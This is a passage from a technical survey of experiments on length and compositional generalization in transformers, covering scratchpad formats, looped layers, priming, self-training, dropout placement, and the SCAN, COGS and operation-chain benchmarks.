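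With signposts and value changes, C\*-RASP programs can simulate any Turing machine, using four scratchpad tokens for each of its steps. Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealized learner generalizes to longer scratchpads of this kind. Real models have a limited number of tokens, but their context is also limited, so they need only about half as many signposts as the context has positions. Training can cover all the signposts by starting each short example at a random one.

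PARITY doesn't need signposts. For the input 0010100, the usual scratchpad and the value-change scratchpad are:

```
after every bit:  E E O O E E E
changes only:     E O E
```

E means even and O means odd. With the usual scratchpad, the network has to find the 40th bit to write the 40th letter, for example, and the distance to that bit depends on the length of the input. The value-change version requires only counting. For the input 1101, which has three ones, the network starts with E and alternates until it has written one more letter than there are ones, giving E O E O. It then writes a separator, repeats the last letter, O, as its answer, and stops.

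Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer networks on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. On PARITY, networks with the value-change format generalized well to twice the training length, while those that recorded every bit failed. Signposts clearly improved generalization on nested formulas. On S5, networks with signposts generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results further. In a simpler version of the swapping task, signposts reduced copying errors, but the networks still updated the state incorrectly on long problems. Value changes prevented most of these update errors, as the theory predicts.

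Kraus and colleagues report results from the best three runs for each format. They chose these runs using problems that included lengths beyond the training range, so typical runs would do worse. On S5 with a training length of 50, only one run generalized. They suspect that these networks needed more training.

The signposts also gave the network part of the solution for nested formulas. They numbered the parts in order of evaluation and gave, for each operator, the numbers of the parts it applied to. In "false OR NOT (false AND true)", for example, NOT is number 4 and points to AND, which is number 3. The network could work through the numbers in order without analyzing the brackets. The experiment therefore shows that networks can learn to carry out an evaluation plan at new lengths when they are given the plan.

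Kraus and colleagues also tried both ideas on three open language models released in 2024 and early 2025, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They put five worked examples in each prompt and used ordinary numbers as signposts. Signposts generally raised accuracy on nested formulas and S5, especially on longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes scored below chance because they stopped following the required format. In another test, the models read a series of variable assignments and had to give the final values without writing out their reasoning. Comments such as "node_a: 9 -> 0" greatly improved their answers. The comments also highlighted the lines where a variable changed, so the models may not have been counting changes as in the theory.

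### New combinations and deeper problems

A scratchpad can also fail on problems that are the same length as those in training but combine steps in a new way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained networks from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. When they varied the tasks, lengths and question formats, performance fell as the test problems became less like the training problems.

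Two operations can form four two-step sequences. After training on three of them, the networks solved every new string that used a familiar sequence, but only 0.01% of strings that used the fourth. When they had to replace the letters twice, which turns APPLE into NCCYR and back into APPLE, they got the intermediate string right but the final answer wrong. In training, whenever the first step replaced the letters, the second moved the first letter to the end, and according to Zhao and colleagues, the networks did the same here.

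In another test, networks that had learned to replace letters and then move one had to perform the operations in the opposite order. Every intermediate string was wrong, but scoring only the final answers would have missed this because they were all correct. The two orders are composition equivalent, meaning they produce the same final string, so the networks could write out the procedure they had learned and still reach the correct answer.

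Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that the test error is at most the training error plus a term for how much the training and test data differ. When the test contains only inputs that could never appear in training, that term alone is twice the largest possible error, so the bound gives no information. The bound applies equally to networks that generalize perfectly, so it can't explain the failures.

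It is also uncertain how well results from these small networks apply to large ones. Three training sequences give a network little evidence that operations can be combined in any order. A pretrained model has been trained on descriptions of many procedures, and Anil and colleagues' coin-flip experiment suggests that it can apply a short example to a longer problem. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and report the same overall pattern. But fine-tuning on a narrow task can itself reduce generalization, as it did in the coin-flip experiment. Zhao and colleagues' networks quickly learned the missing sequence when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the data, so the failure seems to depend heavily on gaps in the training data.

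A model that writes out its steps can do worse than one that answers directly. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned several families of pretrained models to decide whether logical statements are true. Step-by-step models wrote a proof before giving a verdict, while direct models gave only the verdict. Both were trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested on statements with longer proofs.

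Tong and colleagues call a task broad if it contains many different statements of a given size, and deep if its proofs need many steps. Step-by-step models usually did better on two broad, relatively shallow sets of statements, while direct models did better on two narrow sets, by as much as 50 percentage points on the deeper one. That set used versions of the pigeonhole principle, whose proofs can become exponentially long. The principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two.

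The step-by-step models generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often didn't finish their proofs. Longer proofs also give a model more chances to make a mistake. The narrow tasks may also have had easier direct solutions. In one, the model only had to check whether a given statement appeared in a list of alternatives joined by "or". Attention can find a match in one step, while a proof has to work through the list. The proofs in these experiments came from a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, so models that learn their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning might behave differently.

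### Repeated layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it answers. If one pass can carry out one step of a procedure, more passes can solve longer problems without writing out the intermediate steps. McLeish and colleagues got their best addition results from a design with repeated layers. In 2024, Ying Fan and colleagues built looped transformers specifically for length generalization. Their design matches the number of passes to the length of the input and adds the original input again before every pass. These networks handled inputs longer than those in their training data on several step-by-step tasks.

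Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied how this works and where it fails. They compared Fan and colleagues' design with one by Harsh Kohli and colleagues, which reads the input once and uses a random number of passes in training. The networks had three layers and no position encoding. In the main task, the networks received a starting item and a list of relations, such as "the city of the employer of the mother of person 12", and had to name the final item. They trained on lists of up to 11 relations and learned only from final answers.

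The two designs led to different learned procedures. In Fan and colleagues' design, the networks kept the current item at an end-of-input marker. On each pass, attention moved to the next relation, which the network applied to the stored item. In Kohli and colleagues' design, the networks stored each intermediate item next to the relation that produced it, so the computation moved along the list.

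In Fan and colleagues' design, the network also had to keep track of which relations it had already used. Liang and colleagues took the internal vector for the 14th relation, beyond the training range, and replaced it with a version from after the network had used that relation. The network then performed that step correctly in 9.4% of cases. Adding a fixed vector, calculated from relations within the training range, restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without any intervention. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The network was therefore using the same "not yet used" signal at positions it hadn't encountered in training.

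On longer lists, the stored information deteriorated. With 30-token inputs, the network averaged only 5.5% accuracy on steps 12 to 19. Liang and colleagues replaced the vector at the final marker with the one from the same pass on a 20-token version of the list, which raised accuracy to 83.6%. The network could still apply those relations, but the longer input had damaged its record of the current item. The "not yet used" signal also weakened, from about 28 at the 15th relation to 9 at the 23rd.

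This is strong evidence that the network had learned a suitable rule but failed to execute it reliably. If errors become more likely at later steps, accuracy falls faster than it would at a constant error rate. The networks rarely recovered after a mistake, so extra passes did not correct the answer. In a looped network, small distortions can carry over from one pass to the next. A scratchpad has an advantage because it replaces the internal state with a clean token at every step, as Nye and colleagues had suggested.

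Looped networks can also get long problems right without following every step. In another task, they repeatedly multiplied a number by a new one, added 1 and kept the remainder after dividing by a fixed divisor. If the divisor is 50 and the network multiplies by 25, the result depends only on whether the previous value was odd or even, so most of the earlier calculation doesn't matter. With this divisor, networks using Fan and colleagues' design generalized to longer problems, even though Liang and colleagues could find only weak traces of the early intermediate values. With the prime divisors 19 and 29, where there are no such shortcuts, neither design generalized. Fan and colleagues' design did generalize with 11, which is also prime, and the intermediate values were much easier to find in that case.

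## Experiments on training data, curricula and regularization

Changes to training can determine whether a network handles longer inputs, even when its layers, position encoding and input format stay the same. Some of these changes add longer inputs to the training data, while others keep every training input short and change only how training adjusts the weights. Both can raise accuracy at the same test length, but only the second kind requires the network to generalize to lengths absent from its training data.

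### A few long examples

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced train-set priming, which mixes a few long examples into a training set of short ones. Their networks had no causal mask and predicted all digits of an answer at once. The best networks with relative position encodings, trained on sums of up to five digits, got 98% of 15-digit sums right. But networks that had mastered multiplying five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers scored zero when the first number had six digits.

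The team then gave 50 of the 5,000 training examples a first number with 35 digits. The network reached almost 100% accuracy at both 5 and 35 digits, but using fewer than 25 long examples did not have this effect. The 50 refers to long numbers rather than multiplications because, according to the paper, training kept drawing new three-digit multipliers. The network therefore trained on about 75,000 long multiplications in total. When it was trained on short products first and long ones afterwards, it needed about 1,000 long examples and forgot how to multiply five-digit numbers.

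Priming worked only for the lengths it included. Networks primed with 35-digit numbers failed at lengths between the original training lengths and 35 digits, and networks primed with even lengths failed at odd ones. Every position in a 21-digit number also occurs in a 22-digit number, so unfamiliar positions can't explain this. The networks had learned something tied to particular lengths, like the network that could add one-digit and three-digit numbers but not two-digit ones.

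When Jelassi and colleagues spread 500 priming examples across all lengths from 6 to 35, accuracy exceeded 95% at every length. They note that 500 examples alone are far too few to learn long multiplication, so the network must have reused much of what it learned from short products. This fits the theoretical result that a few longer examples can replace many short ones.

### Networks that answer their own training problems

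Priming requires correct answers to long problems. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, let the network produce those answers itself. For addition with the units written first, the procedure is:

1. Train a small network on two million sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers.
2. Generate 50,000 sums with 17 digits and record the network's answers, right or wrong.
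3. On harder tasks, discard answers that look unreliable.
4. Continue training on the original sums and all the self-answered ones, drawing half the examples from the newest set.
5. Add one digit and repeat from step 2.

The procedure works only if the network can already solve problems slightly longer than those it trained on. The procedure could not begin for multiplication without written intermediate steps, because the network's accuracy fell too sharply just past the training range.

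Mistakes can also accumulate, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. A wrong answer to an 11-digit sum becomes a training target, which makes the network worse at 12-digit sums, and its answers to those become the next targets. Lee and colleagues also deliberately added mistakes and found that missing or slightly altered digits did more damage than random numbers, probably because a network can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. Networks tolerated more wrong answers after 20 rounds than after five.

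Two filters limit the damage without access to the correct answers. Since most wrong answers were too short, the length filter discards answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. The voting filter compares several networks trained from different random starts and keeps an answer only if most or all of them agree on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, single networks averaged 31% accuracy, but when at least four of five networks agreed on an answer, it was correct 93.3% of the time. Voting works because the networks tend to make different mistakes. It would not remove a mistake that they all shared, and the length filter would not catch short answers if every answer in the batch were missing the same number of digits.

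| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | none | near-perfect at 100 digits |
| Copying and reversing strings | 10 characters | none | perfect beyond 120 characters |
| Addition, leading digit first | 10 digits | length | above 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | length and voting | near-perfect at 9 × 9 digits |
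| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | voting | success up to 30 moves |

Without a filter, performance on addition written with the leading digit first collapsed after a few rounds, and accuracy on 6 × 6 multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds. A faster schedule reached perfect accuracy on 10 × 10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but it used test accuracy to decide which lengths to add next, which requires correct answers that the basic procedure doesn't need.

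A network that progresses from 16-digit to 100-digit addition in this process has already trained on numbers of about 100 digits by the end, since each round covers only a small step beyond the training range. But in copying and units-first addition, the number of lengths beyond the training range with at least 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. This suggests that the networks were moving toward a rule that extends further, whereas the primed multiplication networks learned each length separately.

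Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that self-training can work for a one-layer NoPE network that writes out each step of a state-tracking task. How far the network generalizes depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as when turning a dial with six positions, a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. When the task is to follow one object through a series of shuffles, many different shuffles move the object between the same two places. These alternatives draw attention away from the relevant step, so the network generalizes only to a fixed multiple of its training length.

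Self-training can repeat that limited gain. In the proof, a network that trains on its own solutions to problems of length 2ᵏ can then solve problems twice as long, so ten rounds multiply the length by about 1,000. Experiments with shuffles of five objects showed similar progress from round to round.

### Longer examples of a related task

Training on long examples of one task can also help a model handle longer inputs on a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer RoPE networks on units-first addition of up to 16 digits, together with two simpler tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits, adding each column without carrying and marking where the carries go. Networks trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. The best networks also trained on the simpler tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, but accuracy stayed low beyond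 that.

The two simpler tasks supply most of the solution. For 47 + 25, with the units first, their answers are 26 and 01, which add digit by digit to 27, or 72 written backwards. The network therefore only has to combine two things it can already do at 32 digits. But training on long subtraction problems also helped, even though subtraction provides the parts of the answer less directly.

Cai and colleagues found similar transfer on strings and mazes. Networks trained to trace a search through mazes of up to 32 locations could do so in larger mazes if they also learned to find shortest paths in mazes of up to 64. Likewise, when the shortest-path examples were the smaller ones, training on searches through larger mazes helped networks find shortest paths in larger mazes.

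Addition didn't improve when the additional task was to copy the first of two long numbers, even though this task used the same format and exposed the model to longer inputs. Unfamiliar positions therefore can't be the only obstacle to adding longer numbers. Transfer between the tasks was strongest when neither task's training length was more than about twice the other's. Transfer also varied between random seeds, and accuracy on the longer sums fluctuated widely even within a single training run.

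The training data included addition and 17-digit numbers, but no 17-digit sums. Length transfer therefore resembles compositional generalization, since the network has to combine a known task with a known length.

Pretraining on ordinary text may also provide related tasks. Cai and colleagues took versions of the language model SmolLM-360M saved at different points in pretraining, then fine-tuned them on addition and mazes. The later the version, the better it handled problems longer than those in fine-tuning.

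The order in which a network encounters tasks can also matter. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports that networks failed to learn two recurrence rules from partly masked sequences when trained on everything at once. They succeeded when training introduced the rules one after the other or began with unmasked sequences. With the unmasked start, accuracy fell when the masks appeared but recovered to 98% within 40 passes through the data. Staged training ended with the same task as training on everything at once, so the improvement came from the order of the stages.

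### Longer training and weight decay

More pretraining can also make a model worse at handling texts longer than its pretraining context. Buitrago and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, first observed this in Mamba-2, a model that reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. It failed on longer texts only after training on at least 7.5 times as much data as the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend.

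In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in transformers. They trained models with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, using a context of about 2,000 tokens, and tested them on RULER tasks with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They trained some of the models with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

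With weight decay, performance on the longer texts peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 of some 80,000 training steps, and then the model lost the ability to handle them. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but the score fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training. The figures for each setting come from the best of three runs, chosen by score on the longer texts.

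Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to length. In ordinary overfitting, a model gets worse on new examples from the same source as its training data. Here the model still fits texts of the training length, so held-out texts of that length wouldn't reveal the decline. Further training seems to favor rules that match competing ones within the training range but do worse outside it. The experiments don't show why weight decay speeds this up.

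### Where to put dropout

Dropout is another standard way to reduce overfitting. During training, it sets a random fraction p of the numbers in a vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which preserves their average. It is off at test time. Vasylenko and colleagues found that its effect on longer texts depends on where in the layer it is applied.

Transformers usually apply dropout before a normalization step that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose every entry is 1 and p is one half. About half the entries become 0 and the others become 2, so the average is still 1 but the mean square doubles. Normalization then divides by √2 instead of 1, and the next layer receives a signal about 29% weaker in training than at test time. In a real transformer, dropout affects only the part of the vector that the latest layer added. The average signal then shrinks by the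 factor

1 / √(1 + κ · p / (1 − p))

where κ is the mean square of that part divided by the mean square of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the signal is about 9% weaker.

Applying dropout after normalization, just before the linear projection (the matrix multiplication that begins the next part of the network), keeps the average of the values the same in training and testing, but still makes them more variable in training. The researchers therefore also developed a version that rescales and shifts the values to preserve their variance. In the 400-million-parameter models, this version greatly slowed the decline, and at 44,000 steps it scored 60% higher than the model with neither dropout nor weight decay.

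They then tested dropout on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, starting from a version pretrained on about 4,000 tokens of context. They limited its RoPE layers to the latest 4,000 tokens, left its NoPE layers unchanged, and trained it on another billion tokens without increasing the context length. The table shows how often each version found a key hidden in a text, and its average RULER score, with p = 0.3 wherever dropout was used:

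| Additional training | Key, 8,000 tokens | Key, 256,000 tokens | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, no dropout | 0% | 0% | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 82.2% | 0% | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout before the linear projection | 100% | 100% | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Variance-preserving dropout | 100% | 99.2% | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

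Trained on texts of at most 4,000 tokens, the model found the key every time at 256,000 tokens, 64 times its training length. But finding a key is one of the easiest long-text tasks. On RULER as a whole, the same model scored only 25.5 at eight times the training length, and dropout lowered its score at the training length from 83.5 to 74.1. Dropout with p = 0.1 lowered that score less, but the model then never found the key at 256,000 tokens.

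Length-dependent scaling of the attention scores, a remedy for attention that spreads over too many tokens, can still help when a model uses variance-preserving dropout. In a model trained on 8,000-token sequences, adding this scaling raised accuracy at 512,000 tokens from 68.0% to 76.2% on tasks that require learning from many examples in the prompt. The two methods therefore seem to address different causes of failure.

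By contrast, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues had reported in 2024 that dropout with p = 0.2 severely impaired generalization to longer sums in addition. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to the placement of dropout before normalization. That is plausible, but their own transformer experiments used text, so they don't show that moving dropout would fix the problem in addition.

### Averaging the weights

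A network's weights keep fluctuating during training, and averaging them over time can remove some of the noise. *Learning What's Missing* (Zsámboki, Levi et al., 2025) tested this on a task in which a network reads a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token not on the list. After a short list, many tokens are possible, but each training example shows only one, so the training signal is noisy. Across 260,000 very small networks, a running average of the weights improved predictions on lists longer than those in training.

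They also trained larger networks on the first 15 to 59 moves of random Othello games and tested them on full games. Averaging again brought the predictions closer to equal probability for all legal moves. However, a fifth of the 100 averaging settings did much worse than the rest, which made the mean result over all settings worse than the result without averaging. Dropout helped some networks on the list task but made no significant difference in Othello.

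Vasylenko and colleagues averaged checkpoints of SmolLM3 without further training. Before averaging, the model, with its RoPE layers limited to the latest 4,000 tokens, never found the key at 8,000 tokens. Averaging ten checkpoints raised its success rate to 41.2%, and averaging 30 raised it to 68.2%. But averaging 30 also lowered success at the training length from 100% to 80.4%.

### Which successes count as extrapolation

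The longest input in training is often longer than the longest problem that came with a correct answer:

| Experiment | Longest problem with a supplied answer | Longest input in training | Success up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming for multiplication | 35 digits | 35 digits | 35 digits |
| Self-improvement on addition | 16 digits | about 100 digits | about 100 digits |
| Addition with related tasks | 16 digits for addition, 32 for the other tasks | 32 digits | about 32 digits |
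| SmolLM3 with dropout, finding a key | 4,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |

Only the SmolLM3 result covers inputs far longer than any in training. Priming shows how little extra data a network needs to learn an additional length, and self-improvement shows how far training can go without further correct answers. Neither result alone shows that the final network has a rule that works at every length. Testing for such a rule requires problems longer than the last ones added, and problems of lengths skipped in training, such as the odd lengths on which primed networks failed.

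A claim of success also depends on which checkpoint the researchers chose. Performance on long inputs can peak and then decline while performance at the training length stays high, so choosing a checkpoint by its results on long inputs, as Cho and colleagues did for addition, can greatly raise the reported accuracy. Claims of failure are also uncertain, because a network that fails at the end of training may have succeeded earlier, or might have succeeded without weight decay. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) finds that performance beyond the training length is sensitive to training settings, in experiments that varied the learning rate and the amount of training data. Two position encodings compared under a single training recipe may therefore rank in the opposite order under another.

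## Experiments on new combinations of known operations

Tests of length generalization use inputs longer than any in training, but there is no similarly clear boundary for new combinations. Whether "jump twice" is new to a network trained on "jump" and "walk twice" depends on which differences from the training examples matter, and researchers have disagreed about this since the first benchmarks.

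### SCAN and COGS

The benchmarks grew out of an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and in their view neural networks give no reason to expect the two abilities to go together. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions:

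```
jump opposite left and walk thrice
→ LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

SCAN has 20,910 commands. After training on a random 80% of them, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" still appeared in every combination. The best network got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. These were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) found that an ordinary transformer does no better, with an error rate of 99.27% on this split.

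When "turn left" replaced "jump", accuracy was 90.3%, because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network was trained to produce it next to other actions. JUMP appeared in training only as a complete answer, which fits the rule that JUMP always stands alone. People assume that "jump" works like "walk" because they know both are verbs.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the network may have lacked evidence for this, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combined commands was 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had the rule "x twice means do x two times" shouldn't need so many. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) nevertheless disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalization.

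Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment of English. Their networks translate a sentence into a logical formula, so "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

```
*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

In COGS, networks translate English sentences into logical forms, whose variables are numbered by each word's place in the sentence, counting from zero. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but the test includes sentences where it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". This is one of 21 ways in which the test sentences differ from the training sentences. The networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training, but the transformers averaged 35% on the sentences that differed.

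Eighteen of the 21 kinds put a familiar word into a familiar sentence structure. The other three require a new structure. For example, the training set contains phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test set uses them as subjects. Accuracy on these three was zero or close to it, and a transformer five times larger did no better overall.

### What higher scores show

Much of the COGS failure came from stopping training too early. Kim and Linzen ended training once the loss on held-out sentences stopped improving. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) found that accuracy on new combinations was often still rising at that point. Removing this stopping rule from the original code raised the score from 35% to 65%. With further changes, mainly to the learning rate and the relative scale of word and position vectors, it reached 81%. Accuracy on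 familiar kinds of sentence was near 100% throughout, so researchers couldn't have used it to make any of these choices. Longer training helped here but eventually harmed Vasylenko and colleagues' models on long texts, and the change didn't show up in ordinary held-out data in either case.

A model that averages 81% may still fail completely on new structures. Lake and Baroni's ordinary transformer scored about 94% on the 18 word-level kinds of generalization. A network with that score and 0% on the three structural kinds would average 80.5%. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the word-level kinds as learning to fill fixed templates.

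SCAN's length test shows a similar limit. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with relative position encodings and the same weights in every layer. When training included answers of up to 26 actions, these networks solved all the commands with longer answers. With the original limit of 22 actions, they solved 20%. At that limit, 80% of the test commands also involve combinations missing from training, so a network that handled the extra length perfectly but failed on every new combination would score 20%. On the hardest splits of CFQ, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, average accuracy was still about 20% with the same improvements.

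Some of the difficulty may come from the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that incidental details of the COGS formulas strongly affect scores, so a network can lose points for how it writes a meaning even if it has combined the words correctly.

### Practising new words

Lake and Baroni's 2023 work changed what the network practises. In their method, called meta-learning for compositionality, every training input is a small language lesson that ends in a question. If "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one and "dax blicket" three red ones, what does "fep blicket" mean? The next lesson gives the words other meanings. Memorized meanings are then useless, and the network has to work them out from the examples in its input. For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created such lessons by exchanging the meanings of words. The error rates fell sharply:

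| Test | Ordinary transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 word-level kinds | 6.08% | 0.87% |

With meta-learning, the error rate was 100% on SCAN's length test and on the three structural kinds of generalization in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new lesson resembles the lessons in training. Exchanging meanings trains the network to treat words of the same type as interchangeable, whereas the original SCAN data did not train it to treat "jump" this way. The architecture could evidently support the right rule, but it needed training data that favoured that rule. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar contrast, in which networks can compose from examples in their input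 but not through ordinary learning in their weights.

The gains are also narrower than they appear in the table. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic on their language of coloured discs. They wrote 100 new strings in the same language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. It got the other 24 right under some assignments and wrong under others, although the assignment should make no difference.

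The rules in the network's training lessons had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn "repeat five times" from examples, but not "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once", which leaves the disc as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules of length four, it became unreliable at that length, much as Jelassi and colleagues' multiplication networks failed at the lengths that priming had skipped. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new strings, so it is possible, though unlikely, that people would make similar mistakes.

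### Chains of operations

In SCAN and COGS, the network also has to work out how the words of a sentence relate to one another. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) removed that difficulty in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* by making each input an explicit list of five operations, followed by six symbols to apply them to. Some operations replace every symbol according to a one-to-one table, and others rearrange the symbols.

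Each of the five places in the list has four operations of its own. Any place can also hold the identity operation, which changes nothing. If every operation stays in its own place, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. If the 21 operations can go anywhere, there are 21⁵, or about four million.

Ramesh and colleagues found that networks trained on a small number of chains of operations could generalize to exponentially many others, and did so much more reliably when they wrote out the intermediate results. If each operation had always appeared in the same position during training, the networks failed on some chains that put it in a different one. Generalizing to such chains required some variety of order in the training data, though not much.

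Results for direct models have been much less consistent. Accuracy on new chains was nearly perfect in some experiments and close to zero in others, sometimes when only the type of operation differed. Pruthi and colleagues attribute much of this inconsistency to how researchers divided chains between training and testing.

### Different chains that do the same thing

Take three of their operations: *sort* puts letters in alphabetical order, *filter* keeps only the vowels, and *mode* returns the most frequent letter, choosing the alphabetically first if there is a tie. They can follow one another in six orders, but the position of *sort* never affects the final answer. Only the order of the other two matters:

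| Order | "banana" | "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| *filter* before *mode* (three chains) | a | a |
| *mode* before *filter* (three chains) | a | nothing |

The six chains compute only two functions, and those two give the same output on "banana". If "filter, mode, sort" is in the training data, a network can answer "sort, filter, mode" by treating it as the same task, without carrying out the operations one after another. These two chains are composition equivalent, and Pruthi and colleagues measured how much of the apparent success of direct models depends on such overlaps.

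To avoid equivalent chains, one test used six random one-to-one tables, each replacing every letter of the alphabet with another. Different orders of these tables almost always give different results, and a check on 1,000 strings found no two chains that computed the same function. Small GPT-style transformers were trained on 80% of the possible chains and tested on the rest. The direct models reached 100% accuracy in training but scored zero on new chains at every length from two to six. Step-by-step models were almost perfect on the same split.

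The zeros are more consistent with a network that learns a separate table for every chain than with one that has too few layers, since some chains had only two operations and a 12-layer network did no better than a three-layer one. For chains of six, the training set contained 576 of the 720 possible orders, which would require 576 tables. A network that applied the operations in turn would need at most 36, one for each operation at each step. Both solutions fit the training data, but the direct models did not learn the more compact one.

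Adding the identity operation to these chains raised the result from zero to near-perfect. Six tables and one identity can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but moving the identity has no effect, so each function has seven equivalent chains. In a random 80/20 split, all six equivalents of a test chain would be missing from training only about once in 15,600 cases. Researchers often add identity operations just to make all inputs the same length, and this formatting choice can make a model that fails completely on new combinations appear to succeed.

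This may explain why Ramesh and colleagues' direct models had limited success with one-to-one tables instead of none. Pruthi and colleagues think it likely that the reported accuracy included training chains as well as new ones, and that identity padding had introduced equivalences. The padding can't explain the scores on chains in which every operation stays in its own place, because no operation in those chains can trade places with an identity. Including training chains in the average could still raise those scores. Neither objection affects the main positive finding, which concerns models that write out their steps.

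### How much overlap matters

Pruthi and colleagues next varied the amount of equivalence gradually, using six string operations that include *sort*, *filter* and *mode*. They grouped the chains into classes and controlled what share of the test chains had a classmate in training. The accuracy of the direct models rose with this share:

| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
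| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained model from Google, showed the same dependence.

"Equivalent" has a very loose meaning in this table. Two chains count as linked if they give the same answer on just 1% of inputs, and a class includes all chains connected through a series of such links. Two chains in the same class may therefore never give the same answer. When Pruthi and colleagues required agreement on 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84% even when the training and test chains shared no classes. They attribute this to weaker overlaps that the stricter rule misses. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that direct models can do well on chains that differ from every training chain on more than 5% of inputs.

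The loose classes create another problem because they have different typical endings. In one class, most chains end with *union* and then *concatenate*, which combine two strings in different ways. Keeping a whole class out of training can therefore remove much of the network's practice with particular endings, as well as the functions themselves. The experiment with random tables doesn't have this problem, so its score of zero is stronger evidence that direct models fail to compose.

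### Where each operation appears in training

Even step-by-step models depend on where in the chain each operation appeared during training. Csordás and colleagues explain that if each layer of a transformer carries out one operation and has its own weights, it learns only the operations that occur at its stage in the training chains. An operation that never comes first in training may then be missing from the layer that handles the first step.

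Pruthi and colleagues measure such gaps through module coverage, which compares how often each operation appears in each position in training and in testing. For chains of k operations, the difference is

D = (1/k) · Σᵢ Σₜ P_test(t at i) · log [P_test(t at i) / P_train(t at i)]

where i runs over positions and t over operations. Suppose there are two operations, and *sort* comes first in 90% of training chains but 10% of test chains. With natural logarithms, the first position then contributes 1.76 to the sum. If an operation appears in a position in testing but never in training, D is infinite. A similar measure compares pairs of neighbouring operations.

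Accuracy fell steadily as D increased, for both direct and step-by-step models. Among step-by-step models, those with absolute position encodings lost more accuracy than those with relative ones, especially on the random tables. Skewing the positions also left fewer distinct chains in the training data, which could have caused part of the decline. Measured against unskewed training data with equally few chains, the effect of coverage on the string operations was smaller but still significant.

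Changing the number of operations had a similar effect. Step-by-step models that were almost perfect on new chains of the training length did well at similar lengths but worse as the difference grew. The experimenters filled unused places with identity operations, so changing the length also changed the operations' positions.

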